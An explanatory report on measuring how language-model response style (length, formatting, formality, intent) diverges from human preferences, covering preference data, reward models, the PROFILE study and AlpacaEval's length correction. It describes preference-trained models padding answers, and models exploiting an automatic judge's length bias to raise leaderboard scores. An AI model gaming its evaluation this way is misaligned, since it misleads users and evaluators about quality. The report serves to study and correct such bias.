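# Measuring how the style of language model responses differs from what people prefer

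## How preferences are recorded and what counts as style

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, but this training alone does not make it an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives a model that has had only this first stage of training the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the name and then continues with unrelated scraps of web text. A model that has gone through the later stages answers in two sentences and stops. Part of the difference comes from training on comparisons, in which people read two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make responses of the preferred kind more likely.

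Researchers often find that models trained in this way write differently from how people prefer, and that the differences are systematic. The differences are in length, formatting, formality, flattery and how the model interprets what the user wanted. To measure them, a study needs a record of what people prefer and a definition of style precise enough that its features can be counted.

### Preference pairs and who supplies them

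The usual record is a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt and a note of which one the reader preferred. Some interfaces ask for more detail, such as a rating from strong preference for the first response to strong preference for the second, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a choice between the two before training on it. Lambert points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown, so both responses may be wrong.

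Much of this data comes from paid annotators. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Other data comes from volunteers, such as visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena, who put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 243,000 conversations from some 90,000 people on the site, compared with about 339,000 from 143 people in a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic. One person's taste in formatting could noticeably affect the Anthropic dataset but would hardly affect the Chatbot Arena data. However, visitors to a website for comparing chatbots are not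 a cross-section of the public either.

Forum votes are a cheaper substitute for asking people to compare replies directly. If two replies to the same post have different numbers of upvotes, a researcher can treat the higher-scoring one as preferred, even if no voter compared the two.

The cheapest source of preferences is an automatic judge, a language model that a researcher prompts to say which of two responses is better. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used 32 models as judges in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They asked each model which response better addressed the user's query and recorded the probability it assigned to "A" or "B". They then swapped the order of the responses and averaged the results, because models tend to favour one position regardless of which response is there. Developers also train models on such judgments, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies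 knows the balance of human and machine judgments used to train the latest models.

People often disagree about these choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with paid comparisons, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, some of which were summaries of Reddit posts. Experts also disagreed in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where 51 practising lawyers compared a model's answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three intended levels of quality. A lawyer's choice between two levels matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66% of cases. The lawyers mostly saw different versions of the answers, so they would probably agree more often about identical texts. Still, preferences are noisy, so even a study that explained them perfectly by style would mispredict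 many individual choices.

### From pairs to a training signal

Comparisons are slow to collect, and training needs a score for every new response the model produces. Developers therefore train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. The link between that number and the recorded choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the two responses have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

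P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises that probability to 88%. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 higher and 2.13 if it scores it 2 lower, so large mistakes account for most of the learning. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes nothing. The scores therefore rank answers to one question and cannot be compared across questions.

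In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps its responses close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference.

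Both methods can work very well. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators preferred outputs from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They also say that the model had learned to satisfy the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than "human values" in general.

Neither loss function distinguishes a response that won because it was right from one that won because it looked thorough. If longer answers win more often, a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and a language model trained against it will write longer answers. Lambert prints answers to the same question from two models with the same ancestry, only one of which had been trained with direct preference optimisation. The answers contain similar information, but the preference-trained model's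 answer is much longer and adds numbered lists and bold labels. He argues that longer answers can feel more complete or trustworthy to someone judging quickly, and that training aims at the average annotator, so users with other tastes get the same long answers.

### Style, substance and three comparisons

Style is how a response presents its content, through its length, formatting, tone and formality. Substance is the correct, relevant and useful content it gives the user. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warm one first acknowledges the stress and then suggests one practice run and a rest. The two replies give much the same advice in different tones. Lambert keeps the word "format" for lists, headings and line breaks, but studies of preference generally treat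 these as style too, partly because they are easy to count. *MedArena* (2026), a study of which answers clinicians prefer, measures style by the number of characters, headers, list items and bold passages, and by whether the response contains citations.

Research on "style gaps" sets different things side by side, and the results answer different questions:

- What models write against what people prefer. The question is whether users would choose something shorter, plainer or less flattering than what they get.
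- What an automatic judge or a reward model prefers against what people prefer. Here the object of study is the measuring instrument or the training signal, and the finding concerns a model's choices, not its prose.
- What models write against what people write. This comparison needs no preferences at all, only two collections of text.

The first comparison requires more than a finding that people tend to pick the longer answer. That finding shows the direction of the preference but not the length people like best, and models may already write at that length or well beyond it. A gap exists only if the typical response is longer or shorter than people prefer.

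The second can produce large differences. Li and colleagues estimated that when two responses are otherwise alike, the one with fewer severe errors wins 63% of the time with human voters and 76% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Some of that difference may come from the design, because GPT-4-Turbo also identified the errors. For speech, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested five automatic judges on pairs of clips with equivalent meaning, one of them richer in content. All five preferred the richer clip, whereas human listeners chose it only 55% of the time. Duration alone does not explain the judges' preference, because clips padded with silence lost more often than they won.

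The third comparison is easily mistaken for the first, but a study of image captions shows that they can give different results. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) used photographs with short captions written by people. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a longer caption for each picture that merged the details of all five of its human captions. The model's caption was longer, denser and less like something a person had typed than the single human caption it was compared with. The 30 participants preferred the model's caption, even after the analysis controlled for length. Anyone who had measured only the distance from human writing and reported it as a fault would have got the participants' preference backwards. The details in the merged caption came from people, so the result does not prove that model prose is better, but it does show that people sometimes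 prefer text that differs from what people write.

### One feature added to the Bradley-Terry model

The same formula that trains a reward model can also measure how much style counts. To rank models, an analyst gives each model one strength and lets the difference in strength determine the chance of winning. To see what a feature such as length contributes, the analyst adds a term for it:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength difference + b × feature difference)

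The fit estimates the strengths and b together from all the votes. A positive b means that, between equally strong models, the response with more of the feature tends to win. This method is called style control when the goal is to estimate model strength at equal style. The feature's unit must be chosen carefully. *MedArena* divides the difference between the two responses' feature values by their sum, so 100 extra characters count for more between short answers than long ones. It then rescales the result to standard deviations.

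Suppose the coefficient b for length is 0.4 per standard deviation, the two models are equally strong, and A's response is one standard deviation longer. The sum inside the sigmoid is then 0.4, so A wins with probability 60% instead of 50%. A's odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) rise from 1 to e^0.4, or about 1.49. That factor is the odds ratio, and it is the same whatever the models' strengths, but the change in probability depends on them. If A's model is stronger by 0.8, the extra length raises its chance of winning from 69% to 77%, which is 8 points instead of 10. If A's model is weaker by 0.4, the extra length raises its chance from 40% to 50%, so a leaderboard that leaves out the length term would show those two models as equals.

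Odds ratios from different studies are comparable only if they use the same units. Li and colleagues fit 29 properties at once, without a term for model strength, and record only which response has more of each property, or that the two are tied. Their 63% and 76% correspond to odds ratios of about 1.7 and 3.2, but these are for having fewer severe errors than the other response, rather than for a difference of one standard deviation.

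### Why style is hard to isolate

The term b measures an association. It would equal the effect of length only if length varied while everything else about the response stayed the same. In ordinary data, a longer answer usually also contains more information, so a reader who picks it may want the information and merely tolerate the length.

In the legal tasks in *JudgmentBench*, lawyers chose the answer of higher intended quality 67% of the time, but quality and length were strongly correlated. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, then had lawyers make 300 more comparisons. If being longer helps the best answers as much as being shorter hurts them, about 66% of their advantage over chance was associated with length. Yang and colleagues decline to call this a bias because good legal work covers edge cases and qualifications, which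 makes it longer.

Researchers can separate length from information by constructing texts for the purpose. Besides the merged captions, Kapur and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini lengthen the original human caption without adding information, so that three girls playing a video game became a total of three girls engaged in the activity of playing one. Participants wanted detail, and they clearly preferred a merged caption to a padded one of matched length. In the same study, longer captions were also more specific when humans wrote them, but not when models did. Readers who take length as a sign of content, which is reasonable enough with human authors, may therefore be misled when the author is a model.

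Length does seem to mislead readers when they would have to check the content to know better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that the answers people preferred were systematically longer than the ones they rejected and tended to score worse on criteria that matter for patient safety. Readers can check a caption against its picture at a glance but can't check clinical advice that way, which may be why padding failed for captions while longer clinical answers won.

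Matching responses on length does not remove every effect of style. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined preferences between descriptions of emotion and tested how well one could predict the winner without reading the content. Length alone gave a score of 56, where guessing gives about 50. Knowing only which model had written each description gave 65.5, and restricting the data to pairs of similar length barely lowered performance. Each model has a recognisable style, and a judge can learn to favour it. When the researchers removed everything that correlated with style, predictions from the remaining content were barely better than chance. That could mean that content had played little part in the preferences. But any statistical correction for style can also remove real differences in quality, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have happened here, because the models with the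 better style were also the better models.

### Why intent belongs with style

Understanding what the user wanted is strictly a matter of substance, but this research considers it alongside length and tone because the right length and tone depend on it. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's simple mistakes. The same answer might suit someone who had asked for a survey of the arguments. In Li and colleagues' data, length was among the three properties that human voters rewarded most in requests for advice, chat and knowledge questions, but not in creative writing or everyday tasks, where novelty and keeping to the user's constraints counted for more.

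Li and colleagues include "clarifies the user's intent" in the same regression as "lengthy", "polite" and "well formatted", and estimate its weight from the same votes. For the 459 queries that they classed as unclear in intent, it was among the top three properties for both human voters and GPT-4-Turbo.

Unlike length, the intent behind a prompt can't be measured directly from the text. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, so they know what they meant. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT mostly judged answers to prompts written by OpenAI's customers, so they had to guess. When annotators reject a response to someone else's prompt as too long or too casual, they rely on a guess about what that person wanted, and the preference pair doesn't record that guess.

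## Ranking the factors behind preferences: the PROFILE study

A preference pair records which response won, but not why. In *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2025), Oh, Kim and colleagues tried to recover the reasons by measuring many properties of both responses and checking which ones correlated with winning. Their method, PROFILE, puts length, formality and intent on one scale. Hu and colleagues had already analysed human choices in a similar way in *DecipherPref* (2023), using GPT-4 to extract the properties. PROFILE extends the analysis to language models, both as writers and as judges of other text.

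When the researchers asked a model for better responses, length rose more reliably than any other property, in all eight models and all three tasks they tested. The property people valued most changed with the task. The study is less convincing about how much people and models differ, because it measured human choices and model writing in different ways.

### The thirteen factors

The researchers took their factors from earlier work on evaluating text. A simple program counts the words and finds those not in the source. UniEval, an automatic metric for text quality, scores fluency and coherence from 0 to 1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, measures the remaining factors.

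| Factor | What it measures | Method | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | Counting | All |
| Novel words | Share of words that are not in the source | Word matching | Summaries, document questions |
| Fluency | Quality of the individual sentences | UniEval | All |
| Coherence | Whether the sentences form a coherent whole | UniEval | All |
| Intent alignment | Whether the summary has the same intent as the source | GPT-4o, yes or no | Summaries |
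| Formality alignment | Whether the summary is as formal as the source | GPT-4o, three grades | Summaries |
| Receptiveness | Whether the response answers the core question | GPT-4o, yes or no | Both question tasks |
| Number of facts | Separate facts in the response | GPT-4o, fact by fact | All |
| Source coverage | Share of the source's facts that the summary contains | GPT-4o, fact by fact | Summaries |
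| Hallucination | Share of facts that do not match the source | GPT-4o, fact by fact | All |
| Off focus | Share of facts unrelated to the main subject | GPT-4o, fact by fact | All |
| Helpfulness | Share of facts that add useful extra information | GPT-4o, fact by fact | Both question tasks |
| Misinformation | Share of facts that may be wrong or misleading | GPT-4o, fact by fact | Both question tasks |

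For the fact-by-fact factors, GPT-4o splits a response into statements too small to divide further, then labels each one. Intent and formality each get one label for the whole summary. One post in the data shows why intent matters. The writer has just lost out on a dream job and asks readers what to do now. One summary says the writer followed the yellow brick road to a dead end. People preferred the other summary, which says the writer got passed over for a dream job and asks what to do next.

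GPT-4o's labels are fairly accurate. In samples of 50, the researchers agreed with 43 of its labels for intent and 46 for formality. Most of the errors were summaries that GPT-4o marked as misaligned because their content was inaccurate, so both factors partly measure the accuracy of the content.

The appendix prints a copy of the off-focus prompt in place of the intent prompt, so readers can't check how the researchers asked GPT-4o about intent. The mistake is probably in the appendix and not in the experiment, because the cost table shows that GPT-4o's output for intent cost less than a third as much as its output for off-focus. One would expect this if GPT-4o gave a single verdict for intent instead of one per fact.

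### From pairs to a factor score

For each factor, a pair of responses is concordant if the preferred response has more of the factor, discordant if it has less, and tied if both have the same amount. Then

factor score = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant + tied).

Suppose people compare ten pairs of summaries. They prefer the longer summary in six pairs and the shorter one in three, and the summaries in the last pair are equally long. The score for length is (6 − 3) / 10 = 0.3. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means the factor has no consistent relation to the choice.

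Ties strongly affect the scores of factors with only two or three possible values. Suppose that in seven of the same ten pairs both summaries keep the intent, and in the other three only the preferred summary does. Intent then scores 3 / 10 = 0.3, the same as length, even though people preferred the summary that kept the intent every time the two differed. If the analyst drops the tied pairs, the score becomes 1.

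*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, keeps these ties in the denominator when scoring the text that models write and drops them when scoring judgments of existing pairs. Human choices are judgments of existing pairs, so it presumably drops their ties too.

The last step is to rank the factors by score, once for people and once for a model, and compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau. This is the number of factor pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones.

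### How the study infers what a model prefers to write

The human choices came from three existing datasets: human ratings that OpenAI collected for summaries of Reddit posts, replies in a Reddit forum for academic questions, and answers that used retrieved documents to respond to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions. The researchers left out pairs that people had rated as ties. The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, and three versions of Tülu 2.5, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

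A single summary written by a model doesn't show which of two summaries the model would prefer. Researchers could compare the probabilities that the model assigns to different summaries, but companies often don't release them. Oh and colleagues instead asked each model to write five responses that would receive scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the response written for a 4 has more of some factor than the response written for a 3, the pair counts as concordant, as if the model had preferred the first. The prompt also defined a good summary as "a shorter piece of text that captures the essence of the original" and serves the same purpose.

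### People and GPT-4o on Reddit summaries

The differences are largest for summaries. The table gives the factor scores for people, for GPT-4o as a writer, and for GPT-4o as a judge of the summaries that people rated.

| Factor | People | GPT-4o writing | GPT-4o judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Formality alignment | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Number of facts | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
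| Source coverage | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Length | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Coherence | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Off focus | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Hallucination | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Fluency | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Novel words | −0.17 | 0.51 | −0.21 |

People most consistently chose summaries that kept the post's purpose and formality, and they tended to reject summaries with many novel words (words not in the post). In summaries meant to score higher, GPT-4o used more words, more facts and a larger share of novel words. The clearest disagreement between people's preferences and GPT-4o's writing is on novel words, where the scores have opposite signs.

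Length has a positive score for both people and GPT-4o, but it is much more weakly related to people's choices than to GPT-4o's targets. A human score of 0.26 means that people in this dataset preferred the longer summary in about 63% of pairs, while GPT-4o's summary for the higher target was the longer one in at least 97%.

Extra length did not help in the summaries of a post about an unpaid gas bill. The writer has moved back to the Midwest, discovers a $500 debt from a house they left in 2012, and asks whether they have to pay it. GPT-4o's summary for a score of 5 has 93 words. It begins with the move and the setting up of utilities, and ends by mentioning that the writer is new to Reddit. The summary for a score of 3 has 61 words and begins with the request for advice about the debt. People preferred the shorter summary. The longer one contains ten facts instead of nine, but covers slightly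 less of the source (0.39 against 0.44). Both summaries include the writer's question about whether they are responsible for the debt, so the longer one is padded but keeps the intent of the post.

The gas-bill case was not typical. Oh and colleagues paid crowd workers to compare summaries of 30 posts that each model had written for different target scores. Each model had three pairs of summaries per post, and three workers judged each pair. The majority preferred the summary with the higher target in 72% of pairs from GPT-4o, 76% from Llama, 69% from Gemini, 68% from Mixtral and 57% from the Tülu model trained with the larger reward model. With 90 pairs per model, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so Tülu's 57% could be chance, but the other four are clearly above half.

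The researchers conclude that a choice between two summaries can hide a disagreement about length, and that training on such choices may make models even wordier. That is possible, but by the same figures, the crowd workers usually liked the summaries that these models offered as improvements. Llama's ranking of factors was one of the least similar to people's, but its higher-target summaries won most often.

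When workers rejected the higher-target summary, the researchers noticed two patterns. If the summaries differed greatly in length, workers chose the shorter one, which usually still conveyed the main point. If the facts were similar, they tended to choose casual wording, such as "Guy" instead of "An 18-year-old male". Both observations come only from these rejections, so they suggest why the rejections happened but not how often.

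### How far apart the rankings are

GPT-4o's ranking of factors as a writer has a correlation of 0.156 with people's ranking. The best of the six models with published figures for summaries, Gemini 1.5, reaches 0.289, and the Tülu model trained with the smaller reward model has −0.156. These correlations are imprecise because each compares only ten factors, which make 45 pairs. GPT-4o puts 26 pairs in the same order as people do and reverses 19, while Gemini 1.5 matches 29 and reverses 16. Correlations between unrelated rankings of ten items average zero, with a standard error of about 0.25, so none of the six models is clearly better or worse than chance.

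The factors also overlap. Longer summaries tend to contain more facts, and summaries with more facts tend to cover more of the source. If length moves up in a model's ranking of the factors, the number of facts and source coverage are likely to move up too. The study therefore has fewer than ten independent comparisons, so chance can shift the correlation even more.

The treatment of ties probably exaggerates the gap. If all five of GPT-4o's summaries keep the intent of a post, every pair ties on intent alignment and adds nothing to the score. A model that never lost the intent would score zero, which would look like indifference to intent. People's score of 0.60 presumably comes only from pairs in which one summary kept the intent and the other lost it. Formality alignment has the same problem, but a zero there could also hide a real fault, because a model whose five summaries were all too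 formal would get the same score.

Of GPT-4o's 19 reversed pairs, 11 involve one of these two factors. The published scores for the other eight factors alone give a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.156 for all ten. Most of the measured disagreement therefore lies in the two factors for which the scores of people and models are hardest to compare, though this does not show that GPT-4o handles intent and formality well.

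### Whether asking for a better summary invites a longer one

The models wrote all five responses in a single reply, starting with the worst. An obvious way to make each summary look better than the last is to add something to it. GPT-4o largely does this in a randomly selected example from the paper, where it summarizes a post about a couple with scabies whose roommate refuses treatment. The first summary gives the situation in a few short sentences, and later ones repeat it with the couple's ages, the recent move and the roommate's lack of symptoms. The study reports no test in which models wrote the best summary first, or wrote each one in a separate conversation. Either test would show how much of the length comes from writing the summaries in sequence from worst to best.

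The wording of the prompts, on the other hand, should have pushed the models towards brevity. For academic questions, the prompt asked for "a concise and efficient answer" without unnecessary elaboration, but GPT-4o's length score was still 0.96. The models treated longer responses as better despite the instructions.

Oh and colleagues made two checks of their own. First, they used 100 posts to compare the target scores with the probabilities that two models assign to their own summaries. The average correlation was 0.975 for Llama and 0.82 for Mixtral. They take this as evidence that the targets reflect what the models would tend to write anyway. But each correlation is based on just five summaries, and they don't fully explain the calculation. Their formula adds up the log probabilities of the words, and every extra word lowers that sum, so longer summaries should normally be less probable.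 They may have averaged over words instead. If the calculation also kept the earlier summaries in the context, the later ones would be more predictable because they repeat so much.

In the second, more useful check, the researchers asked three models for an ordinary response, with no target score, and compared its factors with those of the five responses written for scores of 1 to 5. In every task, the ordinary response was most similar to the one written for a 5. For GPT-4o's summaries, the similarity was 0.90 at level 5 and 0.79 at level 1, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Other differences were tiny, such as 0.854 against 0.849 for Llama at levels 5 and 4. The results suggest that the models' normal writing is closer to the long responses at level 5 than to the short ones at level 1, but the measure combines all the factors, so it doesn't show that ordinary summaries are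 as long as those at level 5.

### Writing compared with judging

Models matched people's ranking of factors much more closely when comparing two existing summaries than when writing their own. When GPT-4o judged summaries, its ranking had a correlation of 0.822 with people's, which means that 41 of the 45 pairs of factors were in the same order. The researchers highlight this gap between generation and evaluation. They also found that GPT-4o criticised its own summaries for details such as exact ages, which are the kind it adds when aiming for a higher score.

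Part of the gap follows from the study's design. As judges, the models compared the same summaries as people had, so any agreement about individual pairs also makes the factor scores similar. Suppose a judge copies the human choice 60% of the time and reverses it 40% of the time, at random. For every factor, 60% of the pairs would keep their sign and 40% would flip, so each factor score would shrink to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the human one. With enough data, the scores would still be in the same order, and the correlation would be 1. This may be why the Tülu model with the larger reward model reached a correlation of 0.644 while agreeing with people on only 52% of pairs. The effect doesn't occur when models write, because their factor scores then come from different texts.

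GPT-4o had a second advantage as a judge, because it had supplied the labels for intent and formality. Its score for formality alignment, 0.77, is higher than people's 0.59. Formality may influence its choices more than people's, or its choices may just agree with its own labels.

The gap is also much less regular outside summarisation. The table shows the correlation with people's ranking for each task.

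| Model | Summaries, writing | Summaries, judging | Academic questions, writing | Academic questions, judging | Document questions, writing | Document questions, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.78 | −0.20 |
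| Tülu 2.5, larger reward model | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Tülu 2.5, smaller reward model | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

In Oh and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's correlation as a writer is 0.56 for academic questions and 0.60 for document questions, and Mixtral does better as a writer than as a judge on both. These figures contradict their statement that correlations on the two question tasks are similarly low.

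One reason for the higher figures is that people's priorities in these tasks are closer to the models'. For document questions, people put receptiveness first (0.36) and length second, though length scored only 0.09. For academic questions, they put receptiveness first (0.25) and length fourth (0.15). Length still came first for all eight models in both tasks. Another reason is that neither question task includes intent or formality alignment, the two factors behind most of GPT-4o's disagreement on summaries.

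Oh and colleagues also compared two reward models with the Tülu models trained on them to find where in training the gap arises. They found that the reward models' factor rankings were closer to people's, and inferred that the misalignment does not come from the reward models. The evidence is limited, because a reward model can rank ordinary summaries much as people do and still reward length too much once a language model starts producing unusually long ones.

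### Using the judge to improve the writer

If a model judges better than it writes, its judgments might help train it. The researchers tested this with the Tülu model that had the larger reward model. The model wrote summaries for the five target scores, compared them in pairs, and ranked them by how often they won. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 4,000 examples in which the summary for each target matched the new ranking. On 500 new examples, the correlation with people's factor ranking rose from 0.111 to 0.156. Fine-tuning on summaries that people had preferred lowered the correlation to −0.111.

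The paper describes the rise as a significant improvement that brings the model level with GPT-4o. But only one pair of factors changed order, which raised the number of pairs in agreement from 25 to 26. GPT-4o isn't a high standard either, since its own 0.156 is indistinguishable from chance. The drop after training on human preferences is larger, at five pairs, but still less than one standard error for unrelated rankings. The paper gives no interval for either change and reports no human comparison of the summaries before and after training. These results therefore can't show that a model's own judgments make better training data than people's choices.

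In the second experiment, a model wrote two summaries of a post, GPT-4o chose the better one and explained why, and the first model used the explanation to write an improved version. Two baselines used no feedback. In baseline A, the model combined its two summaries into an improved one, and in baseline B, it improved each summary separately. The researchers treated each revision as preferred to the original, calculated factor scores for the changes, and compared the resulting ranking of factors with the ranking based on people's preferences.

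| Correlation with people's ranking | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Tülu 2.5, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | −0.07 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Baseline B | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.24 |
| With GPT-4o's feedback | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

This result is stronger because, for all three models, the revisions made without feedback moved away from what people value and those made with feedback moved towards it. But the feedback prompt also included a sentence, missing from both baseline prompts, saying that a summary "aims to accomplish the same purpose" as the original and convey the same key information. That is close to a definition of intent alignment, the factor people ranked first. A fair test would give all three conditions the same instruction.

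One of the researchers read 30 of the explanations and found that intent alignment was the most common reason, appearing in 20, followed by source coverage in 15, the number of facts in 12 and length in 10. Formality appeared in none, although formality alignment has the highest factor score in GPT-4o's judgments. A writer who relied on the explanations would therefore not learn that casual posts call for casual summaries.

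In a third attempt, which appears only in the preprint's results, Oh and colleagues tried to correct the judges. They picked a factor that a judge weighted more heavily than people did and added a sentence about it to the prompt. When they told a Tülu model that coherence was not the main test of a good summary, its agreement with people on 200 pairs rose from 52.9% to 57.8%. With guidance about a factor on which the model and people already agreed, agreement was 53.2%. For Mixtral, the targeted guidance raised agreement from 65.1% to 66.4%, a difference of only two or three pairs. The Tülu result is encouraging but uncertain, because the standard error of a percentage from 200 pairs is about 3.5 points.

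Oh and colleagues call their work on improvement preliminary. They also warn that the datasets may not represent the full range of human preferences, and that their human evaluation was small and covered only one task.

### What is known about newer models

All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the related question of whether assistants adapt when users say how they want to be helped. It didn't repeat the factor analysis, and it used a language model, usually GPT-6 Luna, to simulate users with different personalities. The assistant saw only what these simulated users wrote. A judge, again usually GPT-6 Luna, then gave full, half or no credit for each wish a user had expressed, and these credits were averaged into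 a score from 0 to 100.

Several of these users wanted short answers, and the assistants often served them less well. In travel planning, a user who asked for a brief recommendation and a chance to respond had an average score of 64, while a sceptical user who wanted detailed comparisons had 98. In health consultations, the two users who were short of time and careful about privacy scored about 81, and the two patient, well-informed users scored about 95. In coding, however, a user who wanted brief explanations and no comments in the code scored 92, and the lowest score, 84, went to a learner who wanted worked examples, plain language and some encouragement.

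For the two hurried patients, OpenAI's six models scored between 86 and 100 and Anthropic's four between 73 and 80, while Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B scored 59 and 54. These scores cover both the wish for a focused conversation and the wish to know why the assistant was asking sensitive questions, so they don't measure wordiness alone. The main judge was an OpenAI model, and Deng and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour their own writing.

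PROFILE examined what models write when nobody has specified a length, while *PersonaChatBench* examines whether they adjust when somebody does. A model could do well on *PersonaChatBench* and still write too much by default. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether a response met written criteria, not whether a real person was satisfied, and call for studies with human participants.

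## Correcting an automatic judge for length: AlpacaEval

In the PROFILE study, GPT-4o favoured length somewhat more than people did when choosing between Reddit summaries. This difference matters more when a leaderboard ranks models by a judge's verdicts, because developers can then improve a model's rank by making it wordier. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford University, had this problem, and its creators published a statistical correction in 2024.

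The benchmark has 805 instructions, which the developers picked to represent what people typed into a demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot. The model under test and a fixed baseline model each respond to every instruction. For each pair of responses, a judge gives the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

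The developers randomised the order of the responses but at first did not correct for length, because people in their data had biases similar to the judge's. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, they found that models could exploit the judge's bias toward longer responses in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much adding a one-sentence instruction could change a model's score. They told six models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. Compared with its own ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 each won about 16% of the time with their ordinary answers, but Claude 2.1 won 24.4%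 when asked for detail.

### The length-controlled win rate

The correction adds terms for length and for the instruction to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term)

- The model term is θ(tested) − θ(baseline), the difference in strength between the two models.
- The length term is φ × tanh(d / s), where d is how much longer the tested model's response is and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh rises almost in proportion near zero and levels off at 1, so each further paragraph counts for less than the one before.
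- The instruction term is (ψ(tested) − ψ(baseline)) × γ(instruction), where γ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline and ψ how much a model's chances depend on that. It allows for a baseline that is, for example, much better at coding than at other tasks.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ for every instruction from all the models together. They then hold those values fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard leaves the older scores unchanged.

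To correct the win rate, they set the length term to zero and average what remains:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over instructions of sigmoid(model term + instruction term)

The result is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's. It keeps two useful properties of the original score. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%.

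Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.4 and a φ of 0.9. The benchmark has two instructions, and the model's response to each is longer than the baseline's.

| | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Instruction term | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Extra length, in standard deviations | 1 | 2 |
| Length term | 0.9 × tanh(1) = 0.69 | 0.9 × tanh(2) = 0.87 |
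| Predicted chance of winning | 64% | 54% |
| Predicted chance at equal length | 48% | 33% |

The uncorrected win rate is 59%, so the model appears to beat the baseline, but the length-controlled win rate is 40%. The second response has twice as much extra length as the first, but its length term is only about a quarter larger.

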